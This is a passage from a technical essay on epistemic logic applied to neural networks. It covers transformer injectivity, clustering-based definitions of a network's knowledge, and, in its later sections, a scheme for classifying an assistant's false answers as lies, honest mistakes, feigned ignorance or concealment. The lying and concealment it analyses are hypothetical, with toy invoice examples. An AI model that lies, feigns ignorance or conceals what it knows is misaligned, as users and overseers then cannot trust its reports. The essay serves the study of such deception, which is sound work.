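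The theorem does not say how far apart the vectors are. Two vectors that differ only in the hundredth decimal place count as different.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also measured the distances in trained models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and Python code, and compared all of the roughly 5 billion pairs. They would have counted any distance below 0.000001 as a collision, but found none. The smallest distances were:

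| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Elsewhere the paper gives slightly different minima for the final layer, such as 1.274 for Llama-3.1-8B, but these are also far above the threshold. The closest pairs inspected were pieces of Python code that differed only in line breaks at the end.

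In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and compared the resulting vectors. For Gemma-3-1B, there were again no collisions in more than 343 billion comparisons.

The theorem is about the vectors, not the answers, so many different prompts can still lead to the same answer. According to a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, thousands of people on the social network X posted ChatGPT screenshots that supposedly disproved the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues put 10,000 different passages in front of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", so that the next word was always "dog". In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two vectors were still 6.2 apart.

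The paper's algorithm, SipIt, recovers a prompt from the vectors at every position in one layer. The first vector depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that vector, then does the same for each later position in turn. A prompt of T tokens takes at most T × V trials, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds on average. The last vector alone also identifies the prompt, but the paper gives no efficient way to recover the prompt from it and leaves that to future work.

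### Exceptions and rounding

The theorem allows exceptions. If someone gives two tokens exactly the same embedding (the vector that represents a token at the input), then prompts that differ only in those tokens produce the same activation vector. Nikolaou and colleagues also list non-smooth activation functions and quantisation (storing numbers with fewer bits) as exceptions.

Even after quantising the network weights to 8 or 4 bits, the researchers found no collisions in three models, and the smallest distances grew. They say the distances more than doubled, but their figures show this in only four of the six cases.

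Rounding the activations themselves can merge prompts. In the main follow-up so far, von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no collisions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 8-bit activations, but 1,713 colliding pairs with 4-bit ones. He also gives a condition under which rounding is safe. Suppose the vectors have d coordinates and are all at least a distance m apart. Rounding each coordinate to the nearest multiple of δ moves it by at most δ/2, so it moves a whole vector by at most √d × δ/2. No two vectors can meet if

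> δ < m/√d.

For this model d is 4,096, so the step must be less than 1/64 of the smallest distance.

Ordinary computer arithmetic also rounds, so in practice some prompts must produce the same vector. A vector with 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 2⁶⁷⁸⁰⁰ prompts of 4,000 tokens. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues use a similar count in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* to show that prompts of a fixed length cannot elicit every long output.

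Some collisions, or near-collisions, involve quite short prompts. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that repeating the last token of a prompt changes the final vector less and less as the prompt gets longer, if positional information fades with distance. When Gemma 7B had to count the 1s in a string of about 50, adding another 1 changed the vector by little more than the smallest difference the machine could represent. Different prompts could still always give different vectors, because numbers can be arbitrarily close without being equal.

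### Every prompt in its own cell

Suppose that each run processes one prompt, that the local state is the whole last-token activation vector, and that no two prompts in our set produce the same vector. Then the cell of each prompt x contains only x. If a proposition p is true at x, it is true throughout that cell, so the network knows p. If p is false at x, the network knows not-p for the same reason. The network therefore knows whether p is true for every proposition p that the prompt settles.

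These facts include the answers to problems that the network cannot solve. Suppose a prompt gives a 600-digit number, says that it is the product of two primes, and asks whether the smaller prime ends in 7. The number determines the answer, so the network "knows" it, even if nobody can factor the number. If the network gives the wrong answer, it would seem to be lying.

Training makes no difference to this knowledge. The theorem also holds for the random initial parameters, so an untrained network that produces gibberish knows exactly the same facts about its prompts as the finished model. Under these assumptions, the clause for knowledge reduces to:

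> the network knows p at a run if and only if p is true in every run with the same prompt.

The network's parameters no longer appear in the condition.

The rule that an agent knows every logical consequence of its information already creates a milder version of this problem, which logicians call logical omniscience. Halpern, Moses and Vardi point out in *Algorithmic Knowledge* that this often causes no trouble, because the system's designer ascribes the knowledge and the agent doesn't have to compute it. An agent with a coarse local state may still have only modest information, whereas a network whose whole activation vector counts has the entire prompt as its information.

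Adding enough prompts would make the network ignorant again, but not in a useful way. If our runs include every string of 4,000 tokens, the average cell contains over 2²³⁰⁰ prompts, most of them gibberish, because there are far more prompts than vectors of 16-bit numbers. The network may then fail to know something only because a meaningless string produces the same vector.

### Ignorance that remains

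The network can still fail to know facts that vary while the prompt stays the same. Suppose the prompt is an invoice that does not show whether the customer has paid. If our runs include two with this prompt, one where the customer has paid and one where they have not, both produce the same vector, so the network does not know whether the invoice is paid.

Merging local states cannot add knowledge, so the network does not know this under any clustering of its activation vector either. For the same reason, the small transformers in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* do not know the hidden state even if their full activation vectors count as their local states.

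This kind of ignorance depends on which runs we include. In the example with eight prompts, each prompt has only one run, so an assistant whose local state is the full vector would know whether each invoice is paid, even if none of the invoices said so. To find out what the network does not know about the world outside the prompt, we need to include runs that have the same prompt but differ in the state of the world.

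But even with more runs, the network still counts as knowing the factors of the 600-digit number, because they are the same in every run. To say that it does not know them, we have to change what counts as its information or what counts as knowing.

### Treating nearby vectors as the same

Treating two vectors as the same whenever they are within some distance ε of each other would ignore small differences, but it does not produce a partition. Membership of the same cell must be transitive, and closeness is not. Suppose prompts u, v and w have the one-dimensional vectors 0, 0.8 and 1.6, and ε is 1. Then u is close to v and v is close to w, but u is not close to w.

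We can still say that the network knows p at a prompt if p is true at every prompt within ε of it. Lowering ε can only remove prompts from the comparison, so knowledge of ground facts persists. But the network may know something without knowing that it knows it. Suppose p is true at u and v but false at w. The network knows p at u, because only u and v are within ε of u. It does not know p at v, because w is within ε of v. Since the network at u cannot rule out v, it does not know that it knows p.

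We could restore transitivity by putting two prompts in the same cell whenever a chain of close vectors connects them. That would put u, v and w together, and a long enough chain could join vectors that are very far apart. We could instead round the vectors, which always gives a partition but can separate ones that are close. Rounding to whole numbers, for example, puts 0.6 and 1.4 together but separates 1.4 from 1.6.

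A smaller rounding step does not always give a finer partition. For example, rounding to the nearest half sends both 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.5, while rounding to the nearest whole number separates them. In von Strauss's scheme, the 4-bit step is exactly 17 times the 8-bit step. Because 17 is odd, every boundary between 4-bit cells is also a boundary between 8-bit cells. The 8-bit partition is therefore finer (apart from values exactly on a boundary), and the persistence theorem applies.

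A tolerance prevents verdicts from depending on differences too small to matter, but it is not obvious how large the analyst should make it. A tolerance of 0.5 in the final layer would still separate all 100,000 test prompts in each of the four models in the table. The same tolerance can also have different effects in different layers, since von Strauss found that the vectors generally get longer with depth. Most importantly, distance does not measure difficulty, so the vectors of two 600-digit numbers may be far apart even if the network cannot factor either.

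### Counting only what a limited reader can use

We could instead ask how much of the information in the vector a reader with limited abilities could extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of coded messages intercepted from an enemy. In the usual mathematical sense, the messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, but a reader who cannot break the code can use almost none of it.

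To measure the difference, they choose a family V of predictors that the reader is allowed to use. The usable information that X gives about Y is

> I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Here H(Y | X) is the lowest average error that a predictor in V can achieve when given X, and H(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without X. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to the correct answer. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference between the two is the ordinary mutual information between X and Y.

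Analysts often allow only linear predictors, which add up the coordinates with fixed weights. As *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains, a representation can contain a lot of information about Y but little that a linear predictor can use. Suppose a vector has two coordinates, a and b, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't. The vector determines Y, but no linear predictor does better than guessing. If a later layer adds the product ab as a third coordinate, a linear predictor can be right every time, because a + b − 2ab equals Y.

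Computation can therefore create usable information, although it cannot add to the total. This fits the intuition that a network may work out an answer as it processes a prompt, even though the first layer already determines that answer. Partitions don't show whether information is usable. If a coded message and its plain text determine each other, they have the same cells, so the knowledge clause treats them as equivalent.

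Usable information is an average over prompts, so it does not determine what the network knows at a particular prompt. To define that, we could pick one predictor and use its output as the local state. If the predictor labels each invoice "paid" or "unpaid", the network knows that an invoice is paid when its label is "paid" and every invoice with that label is in fact paid.

Whether the network counts as knowing something now depends on the predictor. A very weak predictor may miss information that the network's later layers use, and a very powerful one may solve the problem itself. If we allow a predictor that can factor 600-digit numbers, the network will again count as knowing the factors.

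Algorithmic knowledge applies a similar idea to individual claims. *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* gives each agent an algorithm that takes a claim and the agent's local state and returns "Yes", "No" or, if it lacks the resources to decide, "?". The agent explicitly knows the claim if the algorithm returns "Yes". Ordinary knowledge, which depends only on the cell, is called implicit. In the factoring example, the network implicitly knows the last digit of the smaller prime, but an algorithm that cannot factor the number returns "?", so the network does not explicitly know the digit.

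*Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* calls an algorithm sound if its "Yes" and "No" answers are always correct. An agent with a sound algorithm implicitly knows whatever it explicitly knows. The algorithm takes only the local state as input, so it returns the same answer everywhere in the cell. If it returns "Yes" for p, then p must be true throughout the cell.

An agent can lose explicit knowledge when its local states are refined. The algorithm then receives a different input, perhaps one too long to process in time, and its answer may change from "Yes" to "?". An agent also may not explicitly know the consequences of what it explicitly knows.

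For a neural network, we still have to specify which algorithm counts as the network's own. One candidate is to query the network and read its answer. Under that choice, a network that answers "no" after working out that the answer is "yes" would not count as knowing it, so we could never describe a network as concealing what it knows.

### Grouping prompts by what the network does with them

A third approach ignores differences between prompts unless they affect some computation we care about. In automata theory, for example, two strings count as equivalent if, whatever we add to the end of both, the machine accepts both or neither. If the machine accepts only strings with an even number of a's, strings of every length fall into two groups, even and odd. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the groups for any language that a finite automaton can recognise are exactly the states of the smallest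 automaton that recognises it.

Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, define a similar grouping for language models. The analyst chooses a computation, a set of contexts, and which features of the result to observe. Two inputs have the same "computation-relative type" if the observed results are the same in every chosen context. Because the results must be exactly equal, the relation is transitive and the types form a partition. Park and Choi also suggest that a model reuses an internal component for inputs of the same type. They test only behaviour and leave the search for such components to future work, but the definition of types does not depend on finding them.

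We can apply this to the assistant that answers "paid" to all eight invoice prompts. Suppose we give it various follow-up instructions and observe its responses:

| Contexts | Responses | Cells | Where does the assistant know whether the invoice is paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the original question only | "paid" every time | {1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8} | nowhere |
| also "write a reminder if payment is due" | reminders for 5 to 8 only | {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} | everywhere |
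| also "copy out the invoice" | eight different copies | one for each prompt | everywhere |

Adding contexts can only refine the partition, because two inputs must then agree in more contexts to share a cell. Observing more detail in each response can also only refine it, so the persistence theorem applies in both cases.

The second row gives a reason to say that the assistant knows which invoices are unpaid, since it acts on the difference. The third row brings back the original problem. A network that can copy out a 600-digit number treats every such number differently, so it would again count as knowing the factors. To avoid this, we would have to leave out the copying instruction, or observe only whether the network's response depends on the last digit of the smaller prime.

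Even exact output probabilities could have the same effect as copying, because they may differ slightly for every prompt. The approach ties knowledge to what the network can do, but the analyst must decide which of its abilities are relevant to p. Park and Choi note that the types are also specific to one version of the network, since further training can change which inputs it treats alike.

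## How can a verdict be tested across several clusterings?

Clusterings A and D cross, and two clusterings from different runs of k-means, or from different layers of a network, will usually cross as well. The persistence theorem cannot carry verdicts from one such clustering to the other. It does connect both clusterings to their common refinement and their common coarsening, and this gives a test for any family of clusterings of the same points:

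- If the network knows p at a point under the common coarsening, it knows p there under every clustering in the family.
- If the network does not know p at a point under the common refinement, it does not know p there under any clustering in the family.

Both statements follow from the theorem, because every clustering in the family is finer than the common coarsening and coarser than the common refinement. If neither condition holds, the test is inconclusive.

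### Computing the two partitions

To find the common refinement, we list each point's labels under all the clusterings and put two points in the same cell if their lists are identical. For example, prompts 4 and 6 are together in A's large cell and in D's cell {4,6}, so they are in the same cell of the common refinement of A and D.

To find the common coarsening, we draw a dot for every cell of every clustering and join two dots if their cells share a prompt. The cells in each connected component merge into one cell of the common coarsening. A's cell {1,2} overlaps D's cells {1,5} and {2,3}. Those two cells of D also overlap A's large cell, which overlaps D's other two cells as well. All six dots are therefore connected, so the common coarsening of A and D is a single cell containing all eight prompts.

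Both calculations take little more than one pass through the labels, but the common refinement can become too fine as the family of clusterings grows. Its number of cells can be as high as the product of the numbers of groups in the separate clusterings, up to the number of points. Two clusterings with 64 groups each can produce 4,096 cells, and ten with 20 groups each can produce about 10 trillion. With a few thousand prompts, such a family could put nearly every prompt in its own cell. The network would then seem to know everything, as it does with small samples, and the test could confirm hardly any ignorance.

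The common coarsening never has more cells than the clustering with the fewest cells in the family, and disagreement about a single prompt can merge its cells. Suppose two clusterings divide 1,000 prompts into the same two halves, except that they disagree about one prompt. That prompt links the two halves, so the common coarsening is a single cell. The common refinement has only three cells, so the disagreement weakens the test for ignorance much less.

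### The test on A and D

In the invoice example, p is still "the invoice is paid".

| Prompt | Is p true? | Under A | Under D | Cell in the common refinement | Under the common refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | knows p | knows neither | {1} | knows p |
| 2 | yes | knows p | knows p | {2} | knows p |
| 3 | yes | knows neither | knows p | {3} | knows p |
| 4 | yes | knows neither | knows neither | {4,6} | knows neither |
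| 5 | no | knows neither | knows neither | {5} | knows not-p |
| 6 | no | knows neither | knows neither | {4,6} | knows neither |
| 7 | no | knows neither | knows not-p | {7,8} | knows not-p |
| 8 | no | knows neither | knows not-p | {7,8} | knows not-p |

Under the common coarsening, the assistant knows neither p nor not-p at any prompt, so the test does not confirm that the assistant knows whether the invoice is paid. The test does confirm that the assistant does not know this at prompts 4 and 6 under either clustering.

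Prompts 2 and 5 show that the converses fail. At prompt 2, the assistant knows that the invoice is paid under both A and D, but not under their common coarsening. At prompt 5, it does not know that the invoice is unpaid under either clustering, but it does under their common refinement. This is because A's label rules out prompts 1 and 2, and D's label rules out everything except prompts 1 and 5, so the two labels together leave only prompt 5.

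We can also treat A and D as two agents, one who sees A's label and one who sees D's. The common refinement then gives their distributed knowledge, and the common coarsening gives their common knowledge. At prompt 2 both agents know that the invoice is paid, but this is not common knowledge, because the agent who sees A's label cannot rule out prompt 1, where the agent who sees D's label would not know that the invoice is paid.

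If the family is a short list, we can check every clustering on it. The network knows p at a point under all of them exactly when p is true throughout the union of the cells that contain the point. At prompt 2 this union is {1,2,3}, and all three invoices are paid. The two-sided test also covers every other partition between the common refinement and the common coarsening, including those that nobody has computed. For A and D, 203 partitions lie in this range. The converses do hold for this larger family, because it includes the common refinement and the common coarsening.

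For nested claims, the positive-occurrence rule determines which partition to use. To confirm that a claim is true throughout the family, we use the common coarsening for the network's positive knowledge operators and the common refinement for its negative ones. For example, suppose the user cannot tell the eight prompts apart, and the claim is "the user does not know that the assistant knows whether the invoice is paid". The assistant's operators are negative here, so we use the common refinement. With that partition, the assistant does not know whether the invoice is paid at prompts 4 and 6, and the user cannot rule those prompts out. The claim is therefore true under all 203 partitions.

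Two clusterings of the same network also have a common refinement, which limits how far they can disagree. In *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement*, Piribauer and Zschuppe (2026) study how refining an abstraction changes the truth of claims in a temporal logic. Some claims, which they call buttons, stay true under further refinement once they are true, as knowledge of a ground fact does. Any two abstractions of one fixed system have a common refinement, so a claim cannot be permanently true after one and permanently false after the other. Piribauer and Zschuppe show that this guarantee fails when all systems are considered at once, where the choice of refinement can make a claim permanently true or permanently false.

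### Which clusterings belong in the family?

Adding a clustering to the family can make a robust verdict no longer robust, but it cannot make a non-robust verdict robust, so an analyst needs a reason to include each clustering.

A clustering can be excluded if it does not fit what the network does. An agent in an interpreted system acts on its local state. *An Abstraction-refinement Framework for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone, 2022) accordingly requires an agent to perform the same action whenever it has the same information. If a clustering merges two prompts that receive different answers, its labels do not determine the answer, so it is too coarse to be the state on which the network acts.

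Every acceptable clustering must therefore be at least as fine as the output partition, which groups points by the network's output. It can be no finer than the partition that groups points by their full activation vectors. Both partitions are themselves acceptable, provided that the vector determines the output. (If the network chooses its words at random, we can treat the probabilities as its output.) So the network knows p under every acceptable clustering exactly when it knows p under the output partition. It knows p under none of them exactly when it fails to know p under the partition by full vectors.

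The limits can be very far apart. Our assistant's output partition has a single cell, while the partition by full vectors almost always puts each prompt in its own cell, by the injectivity theorem.

The output partition is more useful when the answers vary. Suppose the assistant instead answers "paid" to prompts 1 and 2, "unclear" to prompts 3 to 6, and "unpaid" to prompts 7 and 8. Both A and D are now too coarse, since A's large cell mixes "unclear" with "unpaid", and D's cells {1,5} and {2,3} mix "paid" with "unclear". We can repair them by splitting each cell according to the answer:

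- A becomes {1,2}, {3,4,5,6} and {7,8}.
- D becomes {1}, {2}, {3}, {4,6}, {5} and {7,8}.

The repaired D is finer than the repaired A, so the test now gives an exact result for the pair. Under both clusterings, the assistant knows at prompts 1 and 2 that the invoice is paid, knows at prompts 7 and 8 that it is unpaid, and knows neither at prompts 4 and 6. Only the verdicts at prompts 3 and 5 still depend on the clustering.

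A clustering that is too coarse can still be a useful summary. In *A Three-value Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Epistemic Properties*, Belardinelli and Lomuscio deliberately merge states in which an agent may act differently, and allow in the merged state every action allowed in any of its members. If a network knows something under such a clustering, it still knows it after the clustering is repaired, so only verdicts of ignorance need to be checked again.

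### True, false and undefined

The two-sided test can confirm knowledge, confirm ignorance or be inconclusive. Belardinelli and Lomuscio define "knows" so that a claim can likewise be true, false or undefined.

They begin with an order on an agent's local states, where l ≤ l′ means that the agent has at least as much information in l′ as in l. They then define two relations between situations s and s′:

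- The "may" relation holds if the agent's information in s is compatible with its information in s′. Formally, there must be a reachable situation in which the agent has at least as much information as in each of them.
- The "must" relation holds if the agent's local state in s′ contains no information beyond what it has in s.

"The agent knows p" is true at s if p is true in every situation that the "may" relation links to s. It is false if p is false in some situation that the "must" relation links to s. Otherwise it is undefined. If no local state contains more information than another, both relations link exactly the situations with the same local state, and the definition reduces to the ordinary knowledge clause.

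Belardinelli and Lomuscio illustrate this with the muddy children puzzle, in which children can see mud on each other's foreheads but not on their own. In their version, a child may not see all the others and does not know how many are playing. The child's local state records every other child as clean (0), muddy (1) or unknown (−), and replacing a dash with a 0 or a 1 adds information.

Suppose there are up to three children, and write (1,0,−) for the situation where child 1 is muddy, child 2 is clean and there is no information about child 3. We ask whether child 1 knows that it is muddy before and after the children's father announces that at least one child is muddy.

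| Situation | Before the announcement | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | false | true |
| (1,0,−) | false | undefined |

Before the announcement, child 1 would have the same information if it were clean, so the claim is false in both rows. The announcement rules out situations with no muddy child. In (1,0,0), child 1 sees two clean children and concludes that it must be the muddy one.

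In (1,0,−), the claim is not true, because what child 1 has seen is compatible with (0,0,1), where child 3 is muddy and child 1 is clean. But the claim is not false either, because the "must" relation leads only to situations with no information about child 3 and no mud on child 2, and in all of these child 1 has to be the muddy one.

Like the common coarsening, the "may" relation adds possibilities and so makes knowledge harder to confirm. The "must" relation removes possibilities, as the common refinement does, which makes ignorance harder to confirm. Unlike the common coarsening, the "may" relation need not divide situations into cells, because a dash is compatible with both 0 and 1, which are not compatible with each other.

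Belardinelli and Lomuscio shrink a large system by replacing an agent's local states with sets of local states, which can overlap. A smaller set carries more information. A ground fact is true of a merged situation if it is true of all the original situations that the merged one covers, false if it is false of all of them, and otherwise undefined. In one example, two agents each hold an integer that can grow without limit, and the abstraction reduces their local states to six sets for one agent and five for the other.

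Every true or false verdict in the smaller system also holds in the original. Cohen and colleagues' quotients give only a one-way guarantee, which cannot confirm ignorance. The proof assumes that the original system can move between any two situations that the abstraction merges, so that merging does not create situations that never occur. Separate prompts do not satisfy this assumption, since processing one prompt does not lead to processing another. The two-sided test does not need the assumption because it uses only points that occur.

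Dechesne, Orzan and Wang, in *Refinement of Kripke Models for Dynamics*, had already used "may" and "must" relations to confirm ignorance. In one of their examples, a television station broadcasts an encoded bit to paying viewers, who know the code, and to others who do not. The full model has a situation for every combination of bits, so its size doubles with each extra viewer. The paper merges all the paying viewers into one agent and all the others into another, which leaves six situations. In this small model, only the paying viewer learns the original bit from the broadcast. The same is therefore true of the paying viewers in the full model, however many viewers there are. Dechesne and colleagues point out that the "must" relation is needed to conclude that the other viewers do not learn the bit.

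### Refining only where the verdict is undefined

A finer abstraction may settle an undefined verdict, but refining everything would lose the benefit of a small model. *Agent-Based Refinement for Predicate Abstraction of Multi-Agent Systems*, by Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Michaliszyn, gives an automatic way to find where to refine. When a claim is undefined, the algorithm looks for a merged state where some part of the claim is undefined even though all of that part's own relevant parts have definite values. It then looks for original states that the abstraction has wrongly treated as linked, and splits the merged state using a logical condition that separates them.

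They apply this to the claim that bidders in an auction, each with a fixed budget, have common knowledge that the auction will end. The first abstraction records only whether the latest bid is zero and whether it is below the bidder's budget, which leaves the claim undefined. For a bidder with a budget of 10, the first split separates bids of up to 2 from higher ones. After further splits, the model distinguishes every bid up to each bidder's budget, and the claim is true.

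The splitting may go on forever for an infinite system. This version also cannot confirm that an agent does not know something true, because it counts "the agent knows p" as false only where p is false.

In their 2022 framework, Belardinelli and colleagues start from the common coarsening itself, although their claims concern what agents can achieve rather than what they know. In their example, two trains and a controller each choose left or right at a junction. The controller and train 1 work together. There are four situations in which their choices match:

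| Train 1 | Train 2 | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| left | left | left |
| left | right | left |
| right | left | right |
| right | right | right |

Train 1 cannot see train 2's choice, so it cannot tell the two "left" rows apart, or the two "right" rows. The controller cannot tell which train is which, so it cannot tell the two middle rows apart. These links connect all four situations in a chain, so the common coarsening merges them. In the merged state, it is therefore undefined whether train 1 and the controller agreed on left, and whether they have a junction-crossing strategy that begins with this agreement.

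The algorithm identifies this state as the cause and checks whether it can split it safely. Train 1 and the controller both chose left in one half of the table and right in the other, so each knows from its own choices which half it is in. The algorithm therefore splits the state between the halves and leaves the rest of the abstraction unchanged, which makes the claim true. In other cases the algorithm may stop with the claim still undefined, since no algorithm can settle every claim of this kind.

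Refinement can also make a provable property unprovable. *Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement* (Onderka and Ratschan, 2024) describes this problem in early three-valued methods, which treat a step between two merged states as certain only if every member of the first can step into the second. If a single merged state contains the whole system, it certainly leads to itself. If we split it in two, some members of one half may lead only to that half and others only to the other half. Neither step is then certain, so the method can no longer prove even that there is a next state. Onderka and Ratschan avoid this by splitting the system's inputs instead of its states.

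The two-sided test does not have this problem. Removing a clustering from the family can only make the common coarsening finer and the common refinement coarser, so every verdict the test has confirmed stays confirmed.

### Counting how many clusterings agree

The result of a majority vote depends on who chose the clusterings, and persistence makes it easy to manipulate. At prompt 1, the assistant knows under A, but not under D, that the invoice is paid. It also knows this under all 406 refinements of A but under none of the 15 coarsenings of D, counting A and D themselves. An analyst could therefore report a majority of 406 to 1 for knowledge, or 15 to 1 against it, without learning anything new about the network.

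Counting makes more sense when the clusterings come from independent runs of one procedure, such as k-means with random starting centres. The share of runs that agree then estimates how often another run would give the same verdict. If all 20 runs agree about a prompt, we can be 95% confident that at least 86% of all possible runs would give the same verdict.

Agreement across clusterings may still reflect a limitation of the procedure. If every run uses too few clusters to separate paid invoices from unpaid ones, every run may lead to the verdict that the network does not know whether an invoice is paid. The labels from two runs together could still separate the invoices, as they do at prompt 5, but this would not show up in a count of the individual verdicts.

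## Which verdicts about honesty survive a change of clustering?

A false statement can be a lie or a mistake, depending on what the speaker knew. Caminada's *Truth, Lies and BS* uses standard epistemic logic to define a lie as saying something the speaker knows is false. It puts statements about matters the speaker has no proper knowledge of in a separate class of dishonesty. When the speaker is a neural network, a change of clustering can move a statement from one class to the other.

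### Seven verdicts as formulas

S p means "the assistant says p", and S? means "the assistant says that it does not know whether p". K is the assistant's knowledge operator and Kᵤ is the user's. The symbols ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or". The table shows what can happen to each verdict when we change the assistant's partition but not the user's.

| Verdict | Formula | After refinement | After coarsening |
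|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | S p ∧ K¬p | survives | survives or becomes an honest mistake |
| Informed sincere statement | S p ∧ K p | survives | survives or becomes unfounded |
| Honest mistake | S p ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬K¬p | survives or becomes a lie | survives |
| Unfounded statement | S p ∧ ¬K p ∧ ¬K¬p | survives, or becomes informed if p is true and a lie if p is false | survives |
| Honest "I don't know" | S? ∧ ¬K p ∧ ¬K¬p | survives or becomes feigned ignorance | survives |
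| Feigned ignorance | S? ∧ (K p ∨ K¬p) | survives | survives or becomes an honest "I don't know" |
| Concealment | silent about p ∧ K p ∧ K¬Kᵤp | survives | survives or becomes mere silence |

What the assistant says is a ground fact, so it stays the same under every clustering. The rest of the table follows from the positive-occurrence rule and its counterpart for negative occurrences.

An unfounded statement that is false is an honest mistake, and we can call one that is true a lucky guess. Every true statement is then either informed or a lucky guess, and every false statement is either an honest mistake or a lie. No clustering can turn a true statement into a lie, because nobody can know that a true statement is false.

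Concealment depends on both the assistant's partition and the user's. Suppose the assistant does not mention payment, and the user has a bank record for invoice 1 only, so the user's cells are {1} and {2,3,4,5,6,7,8}. At prompt 2 under clustering B, the assistant knows that the invoice is paid and that the user does not know this, so it is concealing the payment. Under A, prompt 2 shares a cell with prompt 1, where the user does know. The assistant still knows that the invoice is paid but not that the user is unaware of it, so the formula for concealment is false. Refining the user's partition can also end concealment, by giving the user the missing knowledge.

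### The answer "paid" at prompt 5

In the original example, the assistant says "paid" at all eight prompts. The verdicts on those statements are:

| Prompt | Is the invoice paid? | Under A | Under B | Under D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | informed | informed | lucky guess |
| 2 | yes | informed | informed | informed |
| 3 | yes | lucky guess | informed | informed |
| 4 | yes | lucky guess | informed | lucky guess |
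| 5 | no | mistake | lie | mistake |
| 6 | no | mistake | lie | mistake |
| 7 and 8 | no | mistake | lie | lie |

At prompt 5, the statement is a mistake under A, because the cell {3,4,5,6,7,8} contains two paid invoices. Under B, the cell is {5,6} and both invoices are unpaid, so the same statement is a lie. The assistant's activations and answer are the same under A and B.

The statement at prompt 5 is also a mistake under D. But the labels from A and D together single out prompt 5, so the statement is a lie under their common refinement. A statement can therefore be a mistake under each of two clusterings but a lie under their common refinement. The common refinement still groups prompt 6 with prompt 4, where the invoice is paid, so by the two-sided test the statement at prompt 6 is a mistake under every partition between the common refinement and the common coarsening.

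### Accusations and acquittals

Lying, feigned ignorance and concealment all require the assistant to know something, so no refinement can overturn a finding of any of them. Honest mistakes and honest professions of ignorance require it not to know something, and a refinement may remove the witness that kept it ignorant. An analyst who finds an honest mistake with a coarse clustering therefore needs to check finer versions of that clustering, which is unnecessary after finding a lie.

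Refinement preserves findings of knowledge but can overturn findings of ignorance, a difference that corresponds only roughly to the one between innocence and guilt. The finding that a statement was informed and sincere favours the assistant, and it survives refinement because it rests on knowledge. Refinement can, however, overturn the complaint that the assistant spoke without knowledge. If the statement was true, the assistant may turn out to have been informed, and if it was false, the complaint may become the more serious one of lying.

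### Persistence does not make an accusation correct

The obvious objection is that under a fine enough clustering, too many statements count as lies. If the local state is the whole activation vector, almost every prompt has its own cell, and any false statement about a fact that the prompt settles is a lie, even if the network is untrained. An assistant that is given a 600-digit number and says it doesn't know the last digit of the smaller prime factor would then be feigning ignorance. If it didn't mention the digit to a user who can't factor the number either, and whose information leaves the digit open, it would be concealing the digit.

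These accusations persist under any further refinement because a cell with one prompt cannot be split, so persistence alone is not evidence that the assistant lied. It supports the claim that the accusation stands if the network's relevant information is at least as fine as the clustering. If the clustering draws distinctions that the network cannot use, the accusation may be an artefact.

So someone who accuses the network of lying must argue that the clustering is not too fine, and someone who defends it must argue that the clustering is not too coarse. At prompt 5, the choice between A and B depends on whether the assistant can use the difference between that prompt and prompts 3 and 4. If it writes payment reminders only for unpaid invoices, as in one of the earlier tests, that is a reason to favor B.

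### When the answer alone establishes a lie

At the other extreme, we could accept only lies that hold under the output partition, the coarsest acceptable clustering, which groups prompts by the network's answer. A theorem by Moses shows when this is possible. If an agent's local state determines whether it performs an action, and it performs the action only when a certain condition holds, then it knows that the condition holds whenever it performs the action. For example, a cash machine that pays only customers with good credit must know that a customer has good credit before it pays. If it loses contact with the bank, it can't know this, so it has to turn away even customers with good credit.

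If the agent acted without knowing that the condition held, the condition would fail at another point with the same local state. The agent would act there too, contrary to the assumption.

In our case the action is saying "paid" and the condition is that the invoice is unpaid. If the assistant says "paid" only when the invoice is unpaid, every "paid" is a lie under every acceptable clustering. If it says "paid" about even one paid invoice, that prompt is in the same output cell as all the prompts it falsely answers with "paid", so none of those false answers is a lie by this standard.

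Suppose an assistant answers all eight prompts wrongly, saying "unpaid" to prompts 1 to 4 and "paid" to prompts 5 to 8. Under the output partition, all eight answers are lies. If the assistant instead answers "paid" to prompt 1, which is correct, the output cells become {1,5,6,7,8} and {2,3,4}. The "unpaid" answers to prompts 2, 3 and 4 are still lies, but the four false "paid" answers, which were lies before, are now honest mistakes.

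This standard misses most of what we ordinarily call lying. People who lie about payment also say "paid" when it is true, which is partly why others believe them. If an assistant says "paid" only when the invoice is unpaid, anyone who hears the answer knows, at least in the external sense, that the invoice is unpaid. We can therefore use the output standard to establish only lies that a user familiar with the assistant's habits could recognize.

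It is just as hard to show that a false statement is an honest mistake under every acceptable clustering. Apart from rare collisions between vectors, this is possible only if the statement is about a fact that the prompt does not settle. If the prompt does settle the fact, the false statement is usually a lie under some acceptable clusterings and a mistake under others. The exception is a statement that the network makes only when it is false, which is a lie under every acceptable clustering.

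### Lying without knowledge

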